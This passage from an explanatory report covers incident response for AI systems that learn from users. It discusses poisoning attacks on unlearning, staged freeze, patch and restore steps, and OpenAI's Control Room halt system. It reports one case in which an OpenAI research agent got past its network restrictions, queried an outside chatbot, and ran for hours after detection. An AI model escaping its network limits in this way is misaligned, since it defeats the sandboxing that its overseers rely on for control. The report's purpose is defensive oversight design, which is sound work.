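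Attackers can also target unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that users can submit data designed to make its later removal slower and require more computation. For now, when a clean version exists, the safest choice is to roll back to it fully and then retrain on the data the operator still trusts.

### Responding in stages

An operator doesn't have to know the full cause of a problem before limiting the damage. The response can start with cheap, reversible steps:

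| Step | What it does | Who might trigger it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze learning | Stops new checkpoints and new shared memories | An automatic monitor or anyone on duty | A few missed updates |
| Patch | Changes the system prompt, blocks a website or hides an item | An engineer on call | Some worse answers |
| Restore | Loads older versions of the affected parts | A named manager, after tests | Honest learning lost and old faults brought back |

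If a system updates every five hours, a one-day freeze skips only about five updates, so a monitor can reasonably impose one without asking for approval. The freeze prevents further drift in the weights but doesn't undo existing drift. If the system searches the web, it can still retrieve new hostile posts during the freeze.

A patch can reduce the harm while staff prepare to restore the system, as OpenAI's new system prompt did before the rollback of GPT-4o, which took 24 hours. But a new prompt does not fix any fault in the weights.

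Stopping a system can be much faster than restoring it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the output of internal research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. The GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours, though OpenAI also had to keep the service running for hundreds of millions of people. Control Room covers only research jobs, and OpenAI has separate tools for taking down its public services, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

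To halt a job, a monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the system refuses the job's next request for model output. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions temporarily. If Control Room fails, the system refuses every request from research jobs that run OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending this safeguard to its other research jobs. An operator whose system learns from users could apply the same principle by blocking new checkpoints from going live while monitoring is down.

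A fast switch helps only if someone uses it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's monitors can now pause a job automatically if the risk is high enough.

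Users can also help start a response. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists user feedback, automated monitoring and employee reports as ways to flag a possible incident. But a hostile group could send false reports to force a rollback and erase what the system learned from honest users. User reports should therefore lead to a review or a short freeze, not directly to a restoration.

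Before learning resumes, the operator can train a trial checkpoint on the cleaned log and test it for the behaviour the attackers wanted. If that behaviour returns, the log probably still contains hostile data, and the operator can search for that data while users stay on the restored version.
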